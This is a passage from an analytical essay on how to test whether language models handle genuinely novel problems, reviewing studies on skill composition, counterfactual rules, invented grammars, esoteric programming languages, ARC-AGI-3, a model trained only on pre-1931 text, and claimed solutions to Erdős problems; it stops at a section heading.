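In the exploratory test, the model is trained on easy problems of one type and then tested on harder ones of the same type. For example, it might count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon in training, and those of a dodecagon in the test.

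In the compositional test, the model is trained on two skills separately and then tested on problems that need both. For example, it is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of polynomials. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

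In the transformative test, the practised method becomes impractical and the model needs a different one. During training, the model counts the words that can be made from a small set of letters by going through the cases. In the test, the model must count the words of length n that can be made from three letters with n − 1 copies of each. The number of cases grows with n, but the model can instead subtract the disallowed words from the total. With unlimited copies there would be 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat one letter n times use too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

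Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each setting. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Test | On the practised kind | On the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Exploratory, geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Compositional | Up to about +70 on one skill | Little or no gain in most settings, +15 in the best |
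| Transformative, matrix rank | +56 | −30 |
| Transformative, other settings | Consistent gains | Near zero accuracy in most |

The exploratory gains had limits. Training on the two easiest levels of whole-number divisor problems raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 at 3%.

Low baseline scores on the component skills explain some of the apparently large composition gap. Accuracy on one of these skills, matching patterns of letters, rose only from 6% to 22%, so accuracy on problems that combine it with another skill could hardly exceed 22%. Where the model scored at least 69% on both skills, it should solve at least 48% of the combined problems if success on one skill is independent of success on the other. A combined score near zero in those cases is therefore evidence of a gap.

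Even then, the product of the two accuracies may overestimate how well the model does on the combined problems. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a solver can't do by applying one skill after the other. In the polynomial example, the solver must also realize that polynomial factors play the same role as the prime factors of whole numbers. A failure doesn't show whether the model couldn't combine the skills or lacked this extra idea.

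The combinations were also new only relative to the 1,000 practice problems. Algebra textbooks explain how to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, and Qwen's pretraining data probably included such explanations. This makes the failures more striking, but a success would therefore not have proved that the model could handle an unfamiliar combination.

The transformative test shows why an evaluator should look at the method as well as the answer. Only one setting had a notable gain, of 10 points, and there the model was still using its old method, which happened to work on the simpler variants. On the matrix problems, practice lowered accuracy on the new kind from 70% to 40%. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened the practised method so much that the model used it on problems where it had previously found a better one.

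Sun and colleagues also gave problems of increasing difficulty to four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, without any extra training. Accuracy fell from near 100% towards zero as the problems got harder. These models are now obsolete, but R1's results still show that a model can fail for reasons other than an inability to combine skills. In about 38% of its wrong answers at the easiest level, R1 had found the right answer and then changed it. On large matrices, it spent less of its reasoning on calculation and more on guesses, although its calculations were more accurate than on small matrices.

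### Practice in combining

Yuan and colleagues suggest that OMEGA's compositional results were weak because its training rewarded the model for each skill separately and never for a combination. To test this, they taught their Llama model all 25 string functions by fine-tuning, under meaningless names such as "func_16". They then hid the definitions, used reinforcement learning to train the model on chains made from some of the functions, and tested it on chains made only from the others.

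Practice on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. Practice on single functions left accuracy on both near zero. A model fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same two-function chains scored 15% on chains of two and at most 2.6% on chains of three, compared with 64% and 27% for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

The model could also apply what it had learned to a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model trained on the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After training on chains of string functions, with no further Countdown training, it solved 35%. A model with the same string-function training but no Countdown basics failed completely.

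A composition gap remained. If the 64% score on two functions reflects an 80% success rate per step, the model should solve 51% of chains of three and 41% of chains of four, but its actual scores were well below these. Yuan and colleagues found that most of the model's remaining errors on chains of three were mistakes within single functions, so longer intermediate strings may explain part of the gap.

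On chains of five, the trained model led the original by 4 points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 points with 1,024. This is evidence against the objection that reinforcement learning only makes a model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally. If that were so, the original model should have caught up when it got many attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model whose entire pretraining data the researchers knew. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

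Other experiments also found that practising the parts is not enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reached this conclusion by comparing practice on separate and combined operations on data structures. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reused most of Yuan and colleagues' functions, found that adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations.

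It is less clear what a model needs before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve short algebra problems and then practised chains of three to five of them. It improved only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. The paper describes this finding as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it will do so only 1.6% of the time. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, some of which their model could already solve, while *Select and Improve* started with longer ones. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. When its model was trained on chains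 of four string functions with reinforcement learning alone, accuracy never reached 3%. Training first on worked examples of combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

Results also depend on the kind of combination. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems with unseen combinations, such as a box that moves and contains objects under gravity, up from almost none. According to the paper, these results differ from OMEGA's because a programmer can merge two simulation modules without inventing a new reasoning step. The model still solved almost none of the problems with qualitatively new kinds of motion.

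These experiments are good evidence that models can learn to combine known parts in a known way, but much weaker evidence that they can work out which parts belong together when nothing in the problem indicates it. They also make combination tests harder to interpret, because if a developer has trained a model on thousands of chained tasks, a new chain is a familiar kind of task even though its contents are new.

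### Longer problems are harder as well as newer

The easiest way to produce an unseen combination is to add steps, but this also makes the problem harder. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) can vary a problem's structure as well as its length. Its program builds a tree of deductions and turns it into a word problem. In one example, Isabella has 17 apples and Lucy has 10 more, so Lucy has 27. John has 11 and Emily has 19, a difference of 8. Lucy has that many more apples than Sam, so Sam has 19.

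A problem is linear if each step uses at most one earlier conclusion. The apple problem is nonlinear because its last step uses both Lucy's total and the difference between John and Emily. On some linear problems, Llama 3 70B was almost perfect even with ten successive steps. On nonlinear problems, the accuracy of all five main models, from 2023 and 2024, fell towards zero as the trees grew to a depth of six steps. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 did better, but they solved only 5% and 11% of the hardest set.

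Nonlinear problems also contain more facts than linear ones of the same depth, so Opedal and colleagues compared problems with equal numbers of facts. A nonlinear problem three steps deep has ten facts, as many as a linear one nine steps deep. Accuracy was still considerably lower on the nonlinear problems in most cases, so the number of facts can't be the whole explanation. Two other differences could also contribute to the drop. Nonlinear problems require the solver to keep track of intermediate results for longer, and to use a rule about equal differences that is probably rare in training data. Testing that rule alone would show how much of the drop it causes.

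They also moved one sentence to the front of some linear problems. This changed neither the facts nor the calculations, yet every model did worse. The models may have done worse because the order was unfamiliar, or because it is harder to reason from facts that are out of order.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on linear MathGAP problems with one to five steps, then tested them on longer ones. As a baseline, if each step is equally reliable, accuracy on ten steps should be the square of accuracy on five.

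| Model | Five steps | Ten steps, predicted | Ten steps, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80% | 64% | 53% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98% | 96% | 88% |

Mordig and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy on longer problems as a sign that models struggle to learn the underlying rules. That is plausible for the smallest Llama model, which scored 21 points lower than predicted. But at ten steps, the 3-billion-parameter version did almost exactly as well as a solver that knew the rules and made occasional slips.

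A better way to separate novelty from length is to change a problem's shape but keep its size. In the arithmetic game Countdown, (a + b) × (c + d) and a − (b ÷ (c + d)) both use four numbers and three operations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked these shapes during reinforcement learning. The models learned to produce shapes they had not seen in training, and using longer problems alone could not have shown this. They mastered balanced shapes, like the first, before deep ones, and remained unreliable on shapes that branch to the right, like the second.

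The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows what can go wrong when a test varies only length. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and enlarged them until accuracy collapsed. Critics replied that the test itself caused some of the failures. Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), for example, pointed to limits on answer length. At about 10 tokens per move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. The limit explains failures on the largest towers, but the models were already failing at around ten disks.

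Another objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the test included such cases and marked every answer wrong. An evaluator should discard those results, because even a perfect solver would have scored zero on them.

The Apple researchers also noticed that a model could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after a few moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. They suggested that such river crossings were rare in training data. Familiarity may well have played a part, but the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas solving the river crossing means searching for a sequence of trips that sometimes brings people back.

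### What small models can show about large ones

Researchers who train a model from scratch can be sure that a combination is new to it. Lake and Baroni did this in 2018 with SCAN, a set of simple commands and the actions they require. Networks trained on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs both alone and in phrases such as "walk twice", almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that the language models of the time failed on larger multiplication and logic problems, and concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training. Both results are now mainly of historical interest.

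*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage? A Data Distribution Lens* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch to write out the steps of simple letter transformations, such as shifting each letter along the alphabet. The models did very well on combinations of transformations they had practised but almost always failed on new ones, although a little fine-tuning on the new combinations fixed this.

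Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, measured how far each test item was from the training data. They generated every arithmetic program with up to six operations from a short list that included addition and sine, millions in total. Their models had to reconstruct a program from 1,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. The researchers placed the programs in a space where distance reflects differences in structure, trained the models on programs from the 80% nearest the centre, and tested them on either unseen programs from that region or programs outside it.

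Performance dropped by more than 30% outside the region, although the programs there used the same operations. More computing power helped, but each further gain required multiplying the amount used. This is strong evidence that these models have trouble with new structures, but perhaps not only because the structures are new. Programs far from the centre may also be more intricate, and distance alone doesn't separate novelty from intricacy. Comparing them with equally long and intricate programs from inside the region would help separate the two.

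A failure in such an experiment may reflect a lack of variety in the training data. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) taught tiny networks 100 made-up facts using 10 sentence patterns. Networks that saw each fact in only one or two patterns could fail to recall it in the others, in some cases however long they trained. Showing each fact in many patterns slowed learning but enabled the networks to recall it in new ones. Voigt and colleagues likewise found that training on a more varied set of programs raised accuracy on unfamiliar ones from about 10% to 19%.

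Frontier models train on far more varied data than these small models, so a failure in a toy model is weak evidence that a frontier model will fail. A success carries over somewhat better, because it shows that a training method can produce a skill the model could not have picked up elsewhere, but it doesn't show that frontier models acquired their skills the same way. The most useful results are probably comparisons that recur across tasks and model sizes, such as the advantage of practising combinations over practising parts. Most of the evidence for that advantage, though, comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

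Skill-Mix shows that generalizing from weaker models can be misleading. In the strictest version of the test, LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters got full marks on 3%, 6% and 22% of two-skill combinations, and on none with three skills. GPT-4, which was already available, combined three skills successfully 66% of the time, so someone who had tested only the LLaMA-2 models might have wrongly concluded that language models could not do this.

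## Testing with rules the model has not met

A new combination still consists of familiar parts, so an evaluator can go further by using a rule that the model has rarely or never met. It is often hard to be sure that a rule is this unfamiliar. A common task with one rule changed may well be in print already, but a freshly generated grammar almost certainly isn't. The evaluator can be certain that the model hasn't read about a rule only if all of its training text is older than the rule.

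### One rule changed

Wu and colleagues call a task counterfactual if it keeps the usual procedure but changes a condition that people normally take for granted. One of their 11 tasks is addition in base nine instead of base ten. Another uses ThonPy, an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, so "qrstu"[4] gives t instead of u.

A model can fail such a task simply because it overlooked the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer depends on which rule applies. For base nine, the model had to give the next whole number. The number after 28 is 30 in base nine, but 29 in base ten. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent when it reasoned step by step.

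| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check under the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base nine instead of ten | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output, counting from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |

Misunderstanding the rule can't explain most of these drops. If GPT-4 had mishandled each carry as often as it failed the check, it would still have got a sum with two carries right 81% of the time. In the chess task, it always located the pieces correctly but judged the moves barely better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

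One worked example raised GPT-4's base-nine accuracy to 48.1%, and 16 examples raised it to 88.4%. The model probably had most of the skill already but defaulted to base ten when little in the prompt discouraged it. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the remaining gap with base ten, where accuracy with 16 examples was 99.9%.

A solver can also get around a changed rule by translating the problem into a familiar one. In base ten, the base-nine numbers 27 and 62 are 25 and 56. They add up to 81, which is 100 in base nine. The solver does the addition in base ten, so only the conversions are unusual. This method is valid, but an evaluator who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model has learned to add in base nine or has converted the numbers to base ten and back.

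### Reruns on newer models

Wu and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models from 2025 on arithmetic in bases seven and ten. The numbers had one to ten digits, and each model had 32 attempts at every problem. All the models solved every base-ten addition problem at least once. On average, 40% of base-seven multiplication problems remained unsolved, the highest share for any combination of base and operation.

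Base-seven arithmetic is harder partly because it takes extra work. Six times five is 42 in base seven, so a model that knows only the ordinary multiplication table has to convert every product. The repeated attempts also show two kinds of failure. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit base-seven additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. A constant 8% chance per attempt would give 93% within 32, so the model could do these sums, but unreliably. The same model never solved a base-seven multiplication with seven or more digits.

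*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which researchers changed facts in a database but kept the wording of the questions and the steps needed to answer them. On questions that required reading only one cell, GPT-5.4-Mini lost nothing and Qwen3.5-9B lost 1.6 percentage points. On questions that needed longer reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B lost 20 points. Since the steps were the same, the model probably reverted to what it had learned in training. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but not zero.

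Among small models, greater size may not help much with unfamiliar rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with rules that contradict ordinary knowledge. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model, so each kept about 55% of its original accuracy.

The most encouraging rerun uses analogies between strings of letters in a scrambled alphabet. Suppose the alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z. If "m q a" becomes "m q t", the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one, and the model must apply that rule to another string. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 such problems in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. Half the problems used neighbouring letters, and half used letters two places apart.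 The human figure comes from an earlier study.

| Solver | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People | – | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4's result is good evidence that the best models can now handle a changed alphabet. The low scores are harder to interpret. Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so GLM-5.3 might do nearly as badly on that. Qwen3.8-27B also scored only 3% on one of the six kinds of problem with wider spacing, repairing a sequence that contains a wrong letter. The model does reasonably well overall, so a score that low could mean that it misinterpreted the task.

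### Changed rules are hard for people too

If people also do worse when the rules change, a drop in a model's performance doesn't show that it was reciting. Wu and colleagues concede that people may do worse under a time limit, but expect them to manage given enough time to think and revise. That is plausible for base-nine addition, and it is also a reason to give models more time and a few worked examples before concluding that they lack an ability.

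Some rule changes add a step for anyone doing the task. Wu and colleagues also had models name a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then shift it to the new one, which takes more work than recall alone.

Researchers have compared models with people on the letter-string problems and drawn different conclusions. As Long and colleagues recount, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse when the alphabet was altered, while people did well either way. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models' trouble was with counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. When GPT-4 could count by running code, it did about as well as people. In a later paper, *Evaluating the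 Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell again found that people did better on average than the three GPT models.

GPT-4's success with code shows that a changed rule can make a model fail by requiring another skill, here counting, that the evaluator didn't mean to test. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could have done the whole task unaided. GLM-5.3's score of 29.5% doesn't by itself show that the model can't reason by analogy, since people can and they scored only 51.5%. The best comparison is between the model's drop in score and the human drop on the same items, with equal time and help.

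### Invented grammars

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues generated grammars at random, so the rules almost certainly appear nowhere else. A grammar is a list of rules for building strings. In a tiny example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become the symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72. This grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The model is given a grammar and a string and must decide whether the grammar can produce it. The researchers generated 200 grammars, some with hundreds of rules, and used strings of up to 50 symbols.

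OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the eight models, at 70.4%, where guessing gives 50%. On the largest grammars, every model was at or below chance. The work needed to check a string against a grammar by the standard method grows with the cube of the string's length. The models' reasoning instead peaked in length early, at about a tenth of the allowed tokens, and then got shorter as the strings grew. Where Petty and colleagues could read the reasoning, they found that models shifted from applying the rules to guessing from superficial features such as the string's length. The reasoning of o3 is hidden, but they infer the same shift from its falling token count.

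This is better evidence about difficulty than about novelty. The small grammars were just as new as the large ones, yet most models did well on them. Deciding whether a grammar can produce a string is also a textbook exercise in computer science, so the models had probably seen the method many times, but they failed to carry it out at length.

Petty and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on the task, found no significant benefit, and concluded that the models' problem wasn't misunderstanding the question. But the training examples gave the right answers without worked solutions, and models with 1 and 4 billion parameters may be too weak to work out the method from answers alone. The researchers tested OpenAI's models, including o3, in April and May 2025, so those scores are weak evidence about current models.

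### Rarely used programming languages

People invented esoteric programming languages mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which do little more than move along a row of memory cells and change the number in the current cell by one. Programs in Whitespace consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets the same 80 programming problems in five such languages and in Python and JavaScript. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but none solved more than 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages, even with several rounds of feedback from running the code.

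Sharma and Chopra could not search the models' training data, so they estimated how rare each language is by counting the public GitHub projects tagged with its name. Python had 684,596. The table shows the counts for the esoteric languages and GPT-5.4's scores on two tests. In the first, the model had only the language's documentation. In the second, from *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), it could also write files and run programs any number of times.

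| Language | GitHub projects | Documentation only | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Sharma and Chopra attribute the sharp drop from 100% in Python to leaving the training distribution. But they also describe the languages as hard by design, and an expert Python programmer would struggle with Brainfuck too. The scores also do not follow rarity among the five languages. GPT-5.4 did as well in Shakespeare as in Brainfuck, even though Brainfuck has almost 200 times as many projects. The models could not program in these languages from a description alone, but the experiment does not show how much of their failure was due to unfamiliarity.

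One test would be to invent a language with the same eight commands as Brainfuck but different symbols. The two languages would be equally hard for someone who knew neither. If a model did much better in Brainfuck, familiarity would be the natural explanation.

When they had tools, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often got around the unfamiliar languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by writing Python programs that generated the required code. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose output of 24,500 characters passed every test. Nobody had suggested this approach to the model. When Sharma and colleagues forbade the use of generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus solved 27, down from 64.

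Using a generator is the same trick as converting a base-nine sum to base ten. Written advice to use one barely helped weaker models, but a small library of ready-made Python functions raised the number of Brainfuck problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64. The high scores count in full for someone who needs working programs, but the results without generators are the relevant ones for judging whether a model can think in an unfamiliar language.

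The tool-based test also separated models that score similarly on familiar work. Six models scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but between 11.3% and 99.7% on the four esoteric languages. That spread is a good reason to include such a test, even though the test mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty.

### Rules the player has to discover

In the tests described so far, the model was told the rule or shown examples of it applied to the same kind of string. Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, leave more for the solver to work out. In versions 1 and 2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, every blue shape might drop until it touches a line. *Leaderboard*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, contrasts these passive puzzles with version 3, which consists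 of interactive games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things.

According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning score in the yearly competition on version 2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Version 3 came out in March 2026, and by December the best competition entry had reached 72.56%. The table shows general models' scores on version 3.

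| Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Baseline | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's agent system | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard setup | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

A score depends as much on the setup as on the model. NVIDIA (2026) obtained its 100% with a system that manages what Opus 5 remembers and which tools it uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score when it was connected to the games through the provider adapter instead.

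OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the likely reason for the early low scores. GPT-5.6's score tripled when OpenAI preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions instead of cutting them off. In one game, no leading model had passed the first of six levels in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with these settings. A model that loses its reasons for earlier moves will have trouble working out the rules, even if it reasons well. The early scores were therefore weak evidence that models can't handle new rules.

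The high scores are strong evidence that current models can discover the rules of small games they have never played. They are weaker evidence that models can handle unfamiliar situations in general, because the games are all of one broad kind and developers have been able to study public examples of it.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve by learning from their mistakes when they repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex published board game. In July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that they did.

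Given the experience with ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator should first check whether the setup lets a model keep useful lessons from one game to the next. As a simple control, the evaluator can give the model good notes from an experienced player. If the model then plays better, it can use lessons but doesn't produce them. If it plays no better, either the setup isn't giving it the notes in a usable form or it can't act on them. Repeating games with the memory erased each time would show how much scores vary by luck.

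### How novelty wears off

Publishing a test makes its rules less novel. Papers explain the format, people post solutions, and developers can generate practice tasks of the same kind. Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent this. A developer who has seen the public ARC-AGI-3 games can build a thousand others, and for a model trained on those, the secret games would be new examples of a familiar kind. In Chollet's terms, succeeding at them would be local generalization, not broad generalization.

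Sharma and Chopra expect esoteric languages to resist this, because the languages have so little commercial value that training on them makes no economic sense. That argument became weaker once someone published a benchmark in them, because a developer with no interest in Brainfuck may still want a high score.

An evaluator can look for wear by making a fresh rule of the same kind and difficulty as the published one. For ThonPy, which counts from 1, the fresh version could count from 3. Let P be a model's accuracy under the published rule and F its accuracy under the fresh rule. The fresh rule may happen to be harder, so the evaluator also needs an older model, trained before the test came out:

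wear = (P − F for the new model) − (P − F for the old model).

Suppose the old model scores 40% under the published rule and 38% under the fresh one, while the new model scores 95% and 70%. The new model is 32 points better under the fresh rule, so much of its progress is real. But its score drops 25 points from the published rule to the fresh one, while the old model's drops 2. The difference of 23 points is the wear, which probably reflects practice on the published version. If the new model instead scores 99% under both rules, either it has become good at this kind of change or the test is too easy to show a difference.

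Practice on a test's format would raise scores on familiar and new rules alike, so testing a new rule in the same format can't detect it. Detecting it requires a control benchmark in another format. The ARC competitions offer a little evidence of this kind. Fields Model and Tufa Labs took the top two places on both version 2 and version 3, so their methods were probably useful for more than one kind of puzzle. But both teams prepared for both competitions, so the results don't show how their systems would do on a format the teams hadn't expected.

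### A model whose training text ends in 1930

Recent material stays novel to a model trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States. Digital computers and programming languages such as Python did not exist yet.

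They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on recent web text. They tested programming on such pairs in a range of sizes. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions, and the model had to write new ones for problems from HumanEval. It had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on code from the web, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every program they got right was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoding function. It did so correctly by copying the encoding function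 and changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues say that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but allowing 100 attempts makes the test very lenient. A model that merely copied the function, with a 1% chance of flipping that sign each time, would succeed at least once in 100 attempts 63% of the time. The case for understanding would be much stronger if the model flipped the sign in most of its attempts and kept it unchanged when the problem called for another forward shift.

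The old-text model and its twin also differ in the quality of their training text, so comparing them doesn't isolate novelty. All the old text had to come from scans of paper, which software often misreads. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The old-text model was thus at a disadvantage on any task, although it did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tests. On knowledge tests, removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the two models.

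The design depends on keeping later text out. A modern document can have the wrong date, and a new edition of an old book can contain a recent introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for phrases too modern for 1930 and used it to remove suspicious documents. They also found that newer transcription software, which uses AI models, tends to insert modern facts into the text it copies.

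Some later text still got into the training data. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal, and the larger model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. So the claim that such models are free of contamination "by construction" is too strong. But the leak seems limited. When the researchers tested the model on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, it assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. A model trained on a lot of later text shouldn't show such a drop.

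Later training stages also exposed the model to modern influences. To turn it into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues took examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour in modern ways. Anyone testing for novelty should use the base model, which has not been through this stage.

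How much leakage matters depends on the test. A stray footnote about the United Nations won't help a model write Python, and an evaluator can search the corpus for computer code. A more ambitious test is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues credit this test to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A single later footnote could reveal the central idea of relativity, so the filter would have to be far better than the one that missed text about Roosevelt.

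## Judging results on unsolved problems

Solving an open problem suggests that a model did more than recall, because it can't memorize a solution that doesn't exist yet. This reasoning assumes that the answer was missing from the training data, and that a model that hadn't seen the answer hadn't seen the method either. People can often check whether an answer was already in print, and they have sometimes found that it was. The second assumption is weaker, because a problem can stay open for decades even though every technique its solution needs has been published.

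### Whether the answer was already in print

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left more than a thousand questions, scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the open ones. The model had found these solutions in published papers, and Bloom pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

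Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake made two months later. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price posted a proof of problem 333 from GPT-5.2, believing this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. GPT-5.2 may still have worked out the proof independently, but nobody can be sure.

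Obscure problems thought to be open have often been solved already. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so over two-thirds of the problems it settled had already been solved.

Barreto asked the site's users to search the literature more carefully, and when he and Price posted a solution to problem 728 in January, nobody could find an earlier one. A search is conclusive only if it finds something, but finding nothing is stronger evidence that a result is new when the problem is famous than when it is obscure. For example, in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, and they would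 almost certainly have noticed if anyone had published a counterexample before.

Another approach uses problems whose answers exist but are unpublished. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, describes a benchmark called First Proof, made of questions that specialists supplied and had answered only in unpublished work. The answers can't have been in the training data unless they leaked, but the specialists' earlier papers may well contain the methods.

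### The results of 2026

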